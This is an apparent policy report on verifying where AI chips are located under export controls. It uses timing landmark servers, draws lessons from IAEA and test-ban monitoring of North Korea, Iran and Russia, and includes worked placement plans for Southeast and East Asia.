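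An enclave that a regulator could trust without trusting its host or manufacturer is still a research goal. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes deriving keys from a chip's physical variations and protecting its computations with masking and redundancy. It also calls for open hardware designs, which people could compare with images of the finished chip. Together, these measures could bring such an enclave closer. Until then, giving the regulator physical access to the landmark can make up for some of the technical weakness. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. A host that lets the regulator's own staff install and service the landmark gives the regulator similar assurance.

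Even perfect attestation would not reveal whether someone had altered the clock the approved program relies on or moved the server. If the server had moved, the regulator would draw the distance bound around the wrong point. Other landmarks can detect both problems.

### Landmarks that time one another

The regulator knows where each landmark should be, so it can check the round-trip times they measure between one another against the map. Kuala Lumpur and Singapore are about 310 km apart, and a round trip through perfectly straight fibre would take 3.1 milliseconds. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur reports that the one in Singapore replied in 2 milliseconds over fibre, then its clock, its location or its report is wrong.

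A plausible time can also be checked, because the landmarks at both ends measure the same route. If Singapore's shortest time to Kuala Lumpur is consistently 6 milliseconds and Kuala Lumpur's shortest time to Singapore is consistently 4, at least one of them is wrong. Measurements from a third landmark, such as one in Bangkok, can help show which.

The number of pairs grows quickly as landmarks are added, and 100 landmarks would have 4,950. Sheng and colleagues avoid measuring every pair by using a statistical method that fills in missing delays and picks out landmarks whose measurements don't fit. They tested it on delays among 100 landmarks, with 10% to 40% of the landmarks corrupted and 30% to 60% of the measurements available. It detected corrupted landmarks more accurately when it had more measurements and fewer landmarks were corrupted.

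These comparisons can't catch a compromised landmark that times other landmarks correctly but falsifies the results for a few diverted chips. To detect that, other landmarks have to time the same chips.

### An estimate that survives false reports

Sheng and colleagues combine the timings so that a few false ones can't decide the result. For every compass direction from the owner's declared location, their method calculates how far away the device could be while remaining inside each landmark's circle. If no landmark were corrupted, the shortest of these distances would be the true limit. To allow for up to k corrupted landmarks, the method discards the k shortest distances and uses the next one.

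The example below uses invented numbers. A chip's declared address is 250 km from a restricted country, ten landmarks time the chip's replies, and the regulator allows for three of the landmarks being corrupted. Distances are measured toward the border.

| Situation | Distances from the ten landmarks (km) | Shortest | After discarding three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip at its declared address, all landmarks honest | 60, 75, 90, 110, 130, 160, 200, 240, 310, 400 | 60 | 110 |
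| Chip 900 km away over the border, three landmarks corrupted | 40, 50, 60, 920, 950, 1,000, 1,050, 1,100, 1,250, 1,400 | 40 | 920 |
| Chip 900 km away over the border, four landmarks corrupted | 40, 50, 60, 70, 950, 1,000, 1,050, 1,100, 1,250, 1,400 | 40 | 70 |

With three corrupted landmarks, a regulator who trusted the shortest distance would conclude that the diverted chip was within 40 km of its declared address. Discarding the three shortest distances gives a limit of 920 km, so the chip fails. The method works because at least one of the four shortest distances comes from an uncorrupted landmark, and the chip can't be farther away than that distance. If a fourth landmark is corrupted, this guarantee no longer holds, and the diverted chip passes.

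The precaution makes the result less precise, raising the limit for the honest chip from 60 km to 110 km, which is still short of the border. But if only three landmarks had been close to the chip, the method would have discarded all the useful readings and kept one from a distant landmark. To tolerate three corrupted landmarks, a regulator needs at least four that could each clear the chip.

Tests on real networks suggest that the method needs many landmarks. Sheng and colleagues tried to confirm the locations of 450 devices in the United States, counting a location as confirmed if they could show that the device was within 1,000 km of it. They confirmed about 80% of locations with 22 landmarks, 85% with 37 and 95% with 450. With the same threshold, they detected all 206 false claims that a device elsewhere in the region was in the United States.

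Those results assumed honest landmarks. The researchers also simulated corruption of 2%, 5% and 10% of the 450 landmarks, and accuracy fell as the share rose. They concluded that the system could withstand 2% corruption with an error rate of 12%. The share in the worked example was far higher, at 30%. A margin of 1,000 km would also be too wide to tell Malaysia from Singapore. Discarding suspiciously short distances is sound in principle, but these results give no reason to assume that a sparse network could lose a third of its landmarks and still produce useful locations.

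### How many landmarks can share one host?

A host state's landmarks are all in one country, close to the chips whose locations it might want to falsify, whereas Sheng and colleagues assume that corrupted landmarks are scattered at random. Suppose a network has 40 landmarks, four of them in one country. The host controls only 10% of the network, but if six landmarks are close enough to give useful timings for a chip in that country, it controls four of those six. The regulator should therefore calculate each host's share of the useful landmarks separately for every group of chips.

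In *ReliableBox*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied how to check where a cloud company keeps its customers' backups. According to IAPS, they showed that an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks could shift an estimated location by about 700 km. That is more than the roughly 600 km between Qingdao in China and Seoul, and more than twice the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Singapore.

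A third of the landmarks is clearly too many for one host state, and a quarter may also be too many. Tampering with a smaller share might still move an estimate by 100 km, enough to confuse Gdansk in Poland with the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. The size of the shift also depends on the formula that combines the measurements, so the figure may not apply to a system designed for AI chips.

If a single fast reply is enough to clear a chip, one corrupted landmark can defeat the test. A simple fix is to require fast replies to landmarks in two different host states, which protects against either host acting alone. Requiring a third host would protect against two working together. Landmarks in the same country should count as one. If an estimate uses ten landmarks and tolerates three false reports, no host should have more than three landmarks, and a limit of two would also tolerate an unrelated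 failure elsewhere.

The same limit should apply to companies. If one cloud provider ran eight of the ten landmarks, a dishonest employee or a single security flaw could compromise all eight, even if they were in eight countries. Sheng and colleagues found that using several internet providers improved both precision and resistance to false reports. But spreading landmarks among companies within one country offers little protection against its government, which may be able to compel all of them.

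### Timing chips from across a border

A government has no legal authority over a landmark server that checks its chips from a neighbouring country, although its hackers might still attack the server. The government can order local data centres to block the messages or telecoms companies to slow them down, but either would only make chips fail the check.

The drawback is distance. The figures below are illustrative and calculated from straight-line map distances. They assume that replies travel at the typical internet speed of 67 km per millisecond of round-trip time, and they use the more lenient fibre limit.

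| Chips in | Landmark in | Distance between them | Nearest place the chips may not be | Its distance from the landmark | Time limit | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | Singapore | 310 km | Hainan, China | 1,980 km | 19.8 ms | 4.6 ms |
| Busan | Fukuoka, Japan | 210 km | North Korea | 570 km | 5.7 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Seoul | Fukuoka, Japan | 540 km | North Korea | 570 km | 5.7 ms | 8.1 ms |
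| Taipei | Naha, Japan | 630 km | Zhejiang, China | 640 km | 6.4 ms | 9.4 ms |

Singapore works well for showing that chips in Kuala Lumpur are not in China, because the reply could take four times as long as expected and still pass. Fukuoka should work for Busan if the data takes a fairly direct route. It doesn't work for Seoul, and Naha doesn't work for Taipei, because the chips are almost as far from the landmark as the restricted country is. Landmarks for Seoul and Taipei have to be in South Korea and Taiwan, where the regulator depends on the host's goodwill and the server's enclosure.

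The November rule has made cross-border timing much less useful in Southeast Asia because, for a chip licensed only for Malaysia, a landmark in Singapore is itself in restricted territory.

*5G CATS* would put a mobile-network cell at the data centre, while the timing server could be in another country. In simulations of a cell with no other traffic, the server could be up to 1,410 km from the chip and still detect an attacker relaying messages from 3,000 km away. The chip would include the cell's identity in each signed reply, and the server would compare it with the phone company's record of where the chip was connected. This check would expose an owner who set up a fake cell. But governments license phone companies, and a host state that could make one falsify its records could undermine the check.

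### Could a landmark stand in an embassy?

An embassy offers strong legal protection inside the host state. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, local officials may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of the mission, search its premises or seize property there. Consulates have weaker protection under a separate 1963 treaty, which restricts entry only to the areas used exclusively for consular work and lets local authorities assume they have consent to enter in a fire or similar emergency.

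The law is less clear about what an embassy may do with a landmark. The 1961 convention lets an embassy communicate freely for official purposes but requires the host's consent for a radio transmitter, so a *5G CATS* cell would need consent and a wired server would not. The convention also forbids using the premises in ways incompatible with the mission's functions, and a government could argue that constantly checking private companies' chips is such a use. A written agreement would settle the matter in advance. Avellar and Grunewald propose using embassies to receive chips for inspection but don't discuss putting landmarks in them.

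Embassies are usually in capital cities, which may be far from the data centres. The nearest part of Singapore is about 290 km from Kuala Lumpur. At typical internet speed, a landmark in the US embassy there could show that chips within about 190 km were outside Singapore. That range covers the capital but not the data centres around Johor Bahru, which are nearly as far from the embassy as Singapore is. The regulator would still need a landmark in a commercial building in Johor to cover those.

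Legal protection doesn't guarantee physical security either. In the 1980s, Soviet workers built listening devices into the structure of a new American embassy in Moscow. A landmark in an embassy should therefore have the same sealed enclosure as one in a rented rack, and its internet connection should be separate from the embassy's network. The host could still cut or slow that connection.

Embassies are most useful as landmark sites in countries where the regulator would never trust a commercial data centre. The United States now licenses some H200 chips to customers in China, and IAPS warned that agents of the Chinese military could probably gain access to landmarks there. The US embassy in Beijing has its own guards and is more than 1,000 km from Russia. If the Chinese government allowed the messages through, a reply reaching a landmark in the embassy within 10 milliseconds could prove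 that a chip licensed for Beijing had not gone to Russia.

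## What does nuclear monitoring show about equipment on a host state's soil?

In the best-known cases, governments interfered with nuclear monitoring equipment openly or in ways that monitors noticed within days. Recovering the lost information was much harder. These cases suggest that a regulator would soon know if a host state shut down a landmark server, but they provide less evidence about whether a host could secretly make the server report false times.

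The evidence comes from two organisations in Vienna. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) collects data from more than 300 stations that can detect nuclear explosions.

### How seals and cameras work together

IAEA inspectors start by counting fuel rods and containers, measuring some of them, and comparing the results with the operator's records. Repeating all of this at every visit would take too long, so they use seals and cameras to check that nothing has moved since the last count. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. The agency has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in place, according to its *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*.

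The most common seal is a numbered metal cap that secures a wire around a container's lid. Before issuing a cap, the IAEA records the unique markings on its inner surface. Inspectors later remove the cap and take it to Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the record. The IAEA handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) warns that seals provide no physical protection. Anyone with wire cutters can remove a seal, but making a convincing replacement is much harder.

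An electronic seal sends a pulse of light through a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records the time if anyone opens the loop. Like a sealed landmark, it erases its cryptographic keys if someone breaks into it. An internal battery powers this protection for about ten years.

A broken seal doesn't show what someone took out of the container, so the IAEA also uses cameras. In a typical storage area, two or more cameras together cover the whole space. They take pictures often enough to capture any moving object at least twice, which shows its direction. Where their views overlap, one camera may photograph someone covering another's lens. Each camera is in a tamper-indicating housing and signs its images along with a time or counter value, so that nobody can pass off old pictures as new ones.

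Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often guards each plausible removal route with two devices chosen so that no single fault or trick could defeat both, such as a seal and a camera rather than two seals of the same type. Similarly, two landmarks in identical enclosures offer less protection than they seem to, because one flaw in the enclosure design could expose both.

Many of the IAEA's systems also send a nightly status report that covers details such as battery charge and signs of tampering. Some of these reports need encryption, since an attacker who learned that a backup battery was dead would know when to cut the main supply. The handbook allows staff up to three working days to review the reports. That would be too slow for a landmark, because a smuggler can fly chips to another country in a few hours.

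Electronic seals could help monitor chips in storage, which landmarks can't time. Inspectors could test a random sample of the servers in a warehouse, lock the rest in a cage and thread a fibre loop through it. The handbook's electronic seal works with more than a kilometre of fibre, enough for a large cage. If the loop and the cage were intact at the next visit, the inspectors would not have to repeat the count. This method would suit the stockpile in Hong Kong, if Beijing allowed it.

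### North Korea removes the seals

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze a reactor and several related plants at Nyongbyon, and IAEA inspectors stayed there to monitor the freeze. On 12 December 2002 North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze, asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it might otherwise remove them itself.

The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes what happened next. On 21 December inspectors reported that the North Koreans had cut most of the seals at the reactor and interfered with the surveillance equipment. The next day the North Koreans did the same at a pond that held over 8,000 spent fuel rods containing plutonium. By 24 December they had also broken seals at the fuel factory and at the plant that could extract the plutonium. On 27 December the government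 told the inspectors to leave.

According to another IAEA account, the inspectors had watched North Korean officials cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. The inspectors took home the cut seals and the recordings from 15 cameras, which documented the freeze up to its last days. But the IAEA could no longer verify that North Korea was not diverting nuclear material. To do so again, it would have had to reinstall its equipment and remeasure the material.

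On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's board called on North Korea to cooperate urgently. Four days later the country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and in 2006 it tested one. The equipment had worked, since other governments knew about the breach almost immediately and had nine days' warning before it, but they failed to stop it.

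### Iran removes the cameras

Under a 2015 deal that lifted sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme, Iran accepted more monitoring than its existing safeguards agreement required. It stopped these voluntary measures in February 2021, but agreed to let the extra equipment keep running. The data would stay in Iran under IAEA seal so that, if Iran returned to the deal, the IAEA could reconstruct what had happened.

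In June 2021 an incident disrupted this compromise by damaging some of the monitoring equipment and destroying data at a workshop in Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran allowed replacement cameras there in December. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that the agency couldn't rule out that the workshop had produced parts in the meantime.

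On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would remove the 27 cameras installed under the deal, along with devices that measured uranium enrichment and the flow of heavy water. The Arms Control Association describes this as retaliation for a censure by the IAEA's board. Inspectors took down the first cameras the next day and stored them, with their data, under seal.

With the cameras removed, the IAEA could not be fully confident that Iran would declare all the centrifuges, uranium ore concentrate and heavy water it had produced since February 2021. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned that Iran could now make centrifuges and divert them to unknown locations, according to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*. The IAEA thought it might still be able to make up for the gap in monitoring if the cameras were back within three to four weeks. Iran and the other parties did not revive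 the nuclear deal in that time.

Iran removed the equipment it regarded as voluntary but kept about 40 cameras because its separate safeguards agreement legally bound it to accept them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. A landmark that a host state accepts as a favour may likewise be among the first things it removes in a dispute.

A host state might also offer to let a landmark record data that the regulator could see only later. By June 2022, some of Iran's recordings had been under seal for more than 15 months. A similar delay would work poorly for chip controls, because in that time a smuggler could sell thousands of chips and close the company before anyone looked at the data.

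### How the test-ban network works

The test-ban treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, but most of its monitoring network is already running. The network has four kinds of station. Seismic stations measure vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations test the air for radioactive particles, which can show whether an explosion was nuclear.

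Negotiators fixed the station locations in the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Protocol* lists the network's stations and laboratories. A host can't legally move a station to a less revealing place, because changing the list requires a formal procedure. But building the network has been slow. Engineers installed the last of Russia's 32 facilities in August 2023, 27 years after the treaty opened for signature, according to CTBTO's *Russia's last global monitoring system station installed, sending data*. BIS moved the boundaries of its chip controls twice in the second half of 2026, so a list of landmarks that took years to change would soon be out of date.

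Host countries operate the stations (Reuters, in The Fiji Times), so the CTBTO needs a way to check the data they send. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes two kinds of check. The first is technical. Operators keep the equipment in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that reports any opening. The station signs its data, and the centre in Vienna excludes data from event detection if the signature fails. Commands to the station also need valid signatures, so that an outsider can't recalibrate it.

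In the other check, analysts look for sudden changes in a station's geophysical background readings and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. If one station reports a strong earthquake that its neighbours missed, something is wrong with that station. Landmarks that measure the network delays between them would provide a similar check.

The comparison matters because digital signatures can't expose every kind of tampering by a host. An April 2026 CTBTO course taught station operators to generate keys and install the matching certificates. If those operators work for the host, the host has some control over the keys. Even if the keys are perfectly protected, a signature can't show that the air reaching a radionuclide station's filter is the same as the air outside.

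### Five silent stations in Russia

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five nuclear engineers. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Two days after the explosion, the two nearest radionuclide stations, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data, and their operators told the CTBTO that they had "communication and network issues".

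By 13 August only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were transmitting. The head of the CTBTO said in a message quoted by TASS that two of the other five, Peleduy and Bilibino, were back by 20 August and were sending their missing data. They could do this because they had stored their readings locally. Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* had proposed short-term archives while the network was still being planned.

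Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, reports a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to go silent independently within days of each other. The calculation doesn't rule out a shared fault, such as a failure in a communications link that all five used. Such a fault would have had to affect much of the country, since the stations at Dubna and Bilibino are about 5,500 km apart. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending data was "strictly voluntary" and that the CTBTO's mandate didn't cover weapons development. His remarks sound more like a defence of switching the stations off than an explanation of a technical fault, but they don't prove that the stations were switched off deliberately.

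The silence didn't hide the explosion. Four of the network's stations had already detected an event at the time of the explosion, according to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors Went Silent Following Rocket Explosion* (2024). Vibrations and sound can show when and roughly where something exploded, but identifying a nuclear reactor requires detecting radioactive particles. Norway found traces of radioactive iodine near its border with Russia, but couldn't tell whether they came from the accident. Russia's own weather service provided clearer evidence by listing four radioactive isotopes detected in a nearby city. Pollack writes that these isotopes confirmed nuclear fission but revealed little else about the engine. If Russia did silence the stations, it may have protected some details of the design.

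Russia faced no formal penalty. The treaty (CTBTO, 2023) requires members to provide data from their stations and forbids them to interfere with verification. It also creates a council that could ask a country to correct a problem by a deadline and could report the problem to the other members. But none of this takes effect until the treaty is in force. Even then, two-thirds of the council's 51 members will normally have to agree on any matter of substance.

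### Was the interference open or hidden?

| Case | Warning | When monitors knew | What they could no longer check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2002 | Nine days | As it happened | Whether nuclear material had stayed in place | Board resolution, then North Korea's withdrawal from the treaty |
| Russia, 2019 | None | Within days | Radioactive particles near the explosion, at least for a time | No formal penalty; some stations resumed |
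| Iran, 2022 | One day | Before it happened | How many centrifuges and how much ore concentrate and heavy water Iran was producing | Warnings, but no quick return of the cameras |

These cases support the idea that a host can't switch off monitoring equipment without being noticed. North Korea and Iran had inspectors on site, which landmarks usually wouldn't have, but when the Russian stations stopped sending data, it was obvious from Vienna. An outage would be obvious even sooner at a landmark that reports every few minutes.

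The cases don't show that secret tampering is rare, because a host that fed false data to the IAEA or the CTBTO without being caught would not appear in the table. North Korea also had little reason to forge data, because it had decided to break with the inspectors. A host that hoped to keep buying American chips would have a much stronger motive to falsify a landmark's times, so the nuclear record provides little reassurance about that attack.

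The weak consequences may be easier to improve on in chip export controls. The IAEA's board and the test-ban treaty's future council need many governments to agree, but BIS can stop approving chip exports to a country on its own authority. It already penalises companies when their governments block end-use checks. BIS could announce in advance that it will suspend new licences if a landmark is offline for longer than a set time, with an allowance for accidents. The threat would have little effect on a country that no longer expected to receive the chips.

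### Iraq's secret programme

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and they reported nothing wrong. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work took place at undeclared sites and some in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre the inspectors had visited for years, so better cameras in the declared buildings would not have revealed it.

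The IAEA responded by looking beyond declared material. In the mid-1990s it began taking environmental samples, which can reveal traces of secret nuclear work. In 1997 its board adopted the Additional Protocol, a model for agreements that give inspectors more information and wider access.

Checks at declared sites can provide clues to undeclared ones. When inspectors began work in North Korea in 1992, the plutonium it had declared didn't match its nuclear waste. This suggested that the country had more plutonium than it admitted, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). The IAEA asked to visit two sites that seemed connected to waste storage, and North Korea refused.

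Monitoring limited to declared data centres would have the same blind spot as the inspections in Iraq. If a company declares one building in Johor and secretly fills another with smuggled chips, every check at the declared building will pass. Scher and Thiergart think regulators should track chips through their narrow supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. A chip registry that began at the factory could include every diverted chip, because a smuggler can't manufacture an H200, whereas Iraq could try to enrich its own uranium.

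A registry would work less well for chips sold before it began. The IAEA had a similar problem in North Korea, where it never managed to verify the country's first declaration of its nuclear material. In 2000 it estimated that verification would take three to four years, even with the necessary work fully under way. BIS would have to reconstruct old sales from company records and ask owners to prove they still had the chips.

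### Treaties, reactors and chips that move

North Korea and Iran had signed agreements that allowed inspectors in. The test-ban treaty gives all its members an equal right to verification and an equal duty to accept it, and lets them protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty. American export controls are not reciprocal in this way. Malaysia had no vote on the rules that BIS applies to Malaysian companies, and it might not be breaking any promise if it shut down a landmark. A formal agreement with the host would help, though North Korea's case shows that even a binding one can fail.

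Nuclear monitoring would be a closer comparison if governments agreed to limit AI development and monitor one another's chips. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test methods that such agreements might require. But a test that relied on American control over chip sales would not show whether the methods would work between rivals that each made their own chips.

Chips are also much easier to move than the things the IAEA usually watches. Gabor Hadfi, who leads its surveillance team, says that infrequent pictures are enough where moving material requires a crane. Technicians can take a server out of a rack in minutes. If the job took four minutes, a camera would need to take a picture at least every two minutes to catch it twice, producing over 260,000 images a year. Software could discard most of these images if they came from a locked warehouse, but not if they came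 from a data centre where people work on the racks every day.

A gap in chip monitoring is easier to repair, however. When the IAEA could no longer monitor Iran's workshops, it couldn't know how many centrifuges they went on to make. By contrast, the chips a landmark serves already exist before an outage, so the regulator can check them again afterwards. If a landmark serving 10,000 chips came back after a week and 9,900 of them promptly passed the timing test, the regulator would know which 100 to look for. To identify them, it would need a reliable list of the chips from before the outage and landmark times it could trust afterwards. It still wouldn't know where the other 9,900 had been during the week, but an owner would gain little by moving thousands of chips abroad and back for a few days of use.

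## How many sites are needed, where, and at what cost?

Published estimates of the number of landmark servers needed worldwide range from several dozen to about 500. The low estimate is for showing that chips are outside certain countries, while most of the higher ones are for estimating where chips are. The highest cost estimate is $12.5 million a year, about the price of 330 AI chips. Placement matters more than the total number, because a city close to restricted territory usually needs its own landmark however many there are elsewhere.

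### Why the estimates differ

IAPS thought several dozen landmarks at most would probably be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. It proposed several each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are mostly far from China and Russia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, a landmark might cover only one large city or subregion.

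Estimating a chip's position takes more landmarks. The unsigned outline that builds on the IAPS report cites a 2022 study by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz, who used 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 machines to locate computers in Europe with a median error below 100 km. According to the outline, Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks.

| Source | Landmarks | Area | Purpose |
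|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Several dozen at most | World | Show that chips are outside restricted countries |
| Kohls and Diaz | 80 | Europe | Estimate positions |
| Sheng and colleagues | 450 | United States | Estimate positions |
| AI Frontiers | Fewer than 500 | World | "Good accuracy" |
| IAPS, as reported by Transformer | 100 to 500 | World | Verify chips near major data centres |

A rough calculation for Frankfurt shows why the purpose matters so much. The nearest restricted territory is the Russian region of Kaliningrad, about 890 km away. At typical internet speeds, a landmark in Frankfurt could show that chips up to about 590 km away were outside Russia. That range includes Paris, Amsterdam, Zurich and Munich. But the landmark could prove that a chip was within 100 km only if the chip was actually within about 67 km. The first range covers nearly 80 times the area of the second.

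Matching the area of Europe would take more than 700 of the smaller circles. Kohls and Diaz needed far fewer landmarks because they estimated each position from several delays at once and did not guarantee a maximum distance. Their median error was below 100 km, so up to half of their estimates could have been off by more than 100 km.

Methods that estimate position also need landmarks for calibration. Sheng and colleagues describe a system that is first calibrated on machines at known locations, to establish how delay relates to distance, and then used to locate other machines. Too few landmarks in a region make that relationship unreliable. A regulator that only wants to show that a chip is not in a particular country can skip this stage and use the speed of light in fibre or in a vacuum instead.

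Spare landmarks explain part of the remaining gap. IAPS described a layout with as few landmarks as possible. If such a layout had 40, putting two or three at each location to guard against outages and tampering would bring the total to between 80 and 120, near the bottom of the later range of 100 to 500.

### Choosing landmarks from a larger pool

A regulator could start with hundreds of possible sites and look for the smallest useful subset. *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (Cho, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to do this. The researchers started with a pool of 780 servers in RIPE Atlas, a public network for measuring the internet. They used these servers to check the locations of 559 commercial VPN servers, whose operators have an incentive to exaggerate how many countries they serve.

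For each reply, they calculated how fast the signal must have travelled if the VPN server was in the country its operator claimed. They rejected the claim if any reply required a speed above 153 km per millisecond, the fastest they had measured between any two landmarks. A regulator could run almost the same test on a chip, with a stricter speed limit, by checking whether its reply arrived too quickly to have come from China.

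Using fewer landmarks can cause this test to miss false claims, but not to reject true ones. For AI chips, too few landmarks would leave more honest owners without proof, but would not clear a chip that was in China.

The table shows how many landmarks each method needed to reproduce the results from all 780.

| How they chose the landmarks | Number | Agreement with the full pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14 | 90% |
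| At random | 50 | 95% |
| At random | 180 | 97.5% |
| From many different networks, far apart | 213 | 99.46% |
| 100 at random, then from different networks, far apart | 280 | 100% |
| From many different countries, far apart | 384 | 100% |
| As far apart as possible | 590 | 100% |

Adding landmarks at random soon brings little benefit. Going from 14 to 50 landmarks raised agreement by 5 percentage points, but going from 50 to 180 raised it by only 2.5.

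The best method for full agreement began with 100 random landmarks, then added landmarks from networks not yet in the set, favouring those far from the ones already chosen. A "network" here is an autonomous system, a part of the internet run by one organisation, such as an internet provider. Cho and colleagues give the result as 32% of the pool in their abstract but 36% in their results, and the second figure matches 280 out of 780.

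Choosing one landmark per country worked worse than choosing the same number at random (94% agreement versus 96%). The researchers thought this was because large countries got too few landmarks. A regulator should be wary of a plan that puts one landmark in each country.

Choosing landmarks to maximise the delay between them also worked poorly for building a small set. The method tends to select servers with slow connections because they appear to be far from everything, but their timings are of little use.

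These results don't show that 280 landmarks would be enough for AI chips. A smaller set can agree with the full pool and still be wrong, because the full pool can miss false claims too. The pool also had 438 servers in Europe but only 122 in all of Asia. A method that works well with several landmarks around Frankfurt may have few good ones to choose from around Johor.

In one respect, the regulator has an easier problem than Cho and colleagues, who wanted a single set of landmarks for targets that might be anywhere in the world. With a chip registry, the regulator would have a declared address for each chip and could start with the nearest landmarks. This would also reduce traffic. At 20 pings per landmark for each chip, checking 10,000 chips would take 156 million pings with all 780 landmarks, but 800,000 with four nearby landmarks per chip.

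### Choosing a building

The best building is the one that gets the fastest replies from the region's data centres, even if another is closer on a map. IAPS recommends a direct connection to data-centre fibre, with as few routers as possible. The unsigned outline adds that the building should connect directly to the internet providers that chip owners use. Some providers send domestic traffic abroad and back, so without a direct connection, messages between two machines in the same city may pass through another country.

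The outline also recommends renting servers from cloud companies to save money, but warns against data centres that use private backbone networks, because these can add delay. Large cloud companies often run such networks, so the two recommendations may conflict. A regulator could rent a server for a month, time replies from known machines in nearby data centres, and keep the server only if the replies were fast enough, since giving up a rented server costs little.

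The equipment should also stay in one place. RIPE Atlas has many small devices run by volunteers as well as its better servers, but Cho and colleagues left the volunteers' devices out of their study, mainly because volunteers can move them or switch them off without notice. A landmark that moves without the regulator's knowledge is worse than no landmark, because every distance bound measured from it will have the wrong centre.

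Timings are less informative over longer distances. Cho and colleagues cite research showing that when a message takes more than 30 milliseconds each way, factors other than distance are likely to account for most of the delay. Indirect routes and slow local connections are common causes, especially outside Europe and North America. Adding other distant landmarks does little to fix this.

Regular measurements between landmarks help identify changes in the network. Long-distance delays typically remain stable for hours or a few days. Cho and colleagues found a correlation of at least 99.5% between the fastest replies in different hours of the same day. Daily calibration therefore seems reasonable for methods that estimate position. A test based on a fixed physical speed doesn't need calibration to set its limit, but the regulator can use the same measurements to find landmarks that have become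 too slow to be useful and need replacing.

IAPS and the outline both recommend more landmarks near restricted borders, and the outline singles out Taiwan and South Korea. Avellar and Grunewald would put landmarks in or near major data-centre hubs. Regulators could follow both recommendations by placing landmarks only at hubs, with more at hubs close to a restricted border, and using each hub's network connections to choose the buildings.

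### Turning the choice into an optimisation problem

No government has published a formula for siting landmarks. The formula below is an original illustration of how to find the cheapest set of sites that still works if any one host state withdraws or tampers with its landmarks.

The regulator starts with a list of candidate sites and works out the annual cost of each, including rent, equipment, security and maintenance visits. Let c be the cost of a site, and let x be 1 if the regulator chooses it and 0 if not. A landmark is usable for a data-centre area if its fastest replies from there are below its time limit, with some margin for bad days. The problem is then:

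minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

so that, for every data-centre area and every host state:

number of chosen landmarks usable for the area and outside that host state ≥ k

If k is 1, each area needs usable landmarks in at least two host states. Landmarks in one state can then take over if those in the other stop responding, or the two sets can check each other's results. But if the regulator requires landmarks in two host states to agree before a chip passes, losing either host stops all approvals. To keep approving chips under that rule after losing a host, the regulator needs usable landmarks in three host states.

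Ordinary optimisation software can solve this problem for a few dozen candidate sites. Getting reliable inputs is harder. Map distances can rule out sites that are too far away, but the regulator needs measurements to know whether the others are usable. Because the rules may change, it should also run the calculation for several possible lists of restricted countries. It may be worth paying more for a site that is useful under all of them.

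Some areas will have no foreign landmark close enough. For these areas, the calculation should allow the regulator to pay for regular inspections instead, or accept two landmarks in different buildings under the same host. Without either option, the software would report that no solution exists.

### A worked plan for Singapore, Johor, Hanoi and Taipei

Suppose AI chips are legally installed in Singapore, Johor Bahru, Hanoi and Taipei, and the regulator only needs to show that they are not in China. The figures below come from approximate straight-line map distances. The last column assumes typical internet speed and the fibre limit.

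| Landmark | Nearest part of China | Distance | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Can clear chips up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 1,980 km | 19.8 ms | 13.2 ms | 1,320 km away |
| Johor Bahru | Hainan | 1,960 km | 19.6 ms | 13.1 ms | 1,310 km away |
| Taipei | Fujian | 170 km | 1.7 ms | 1.1 ms | 110 km away |
| Hanoi | Guangxi | 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms | 90 km away |

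A landmark in Singapore can easily check chips in Johor from outside Malaysia. Johor Bahru is about 20 km from central Singapore, so a reply should take around 0.3 milliseconds at typical speed. Even with a long detour, it would probably arrive within the limit of nearly 20 milliseconds. A landmark in Johor Bahru could check chips in Singapore equally well.

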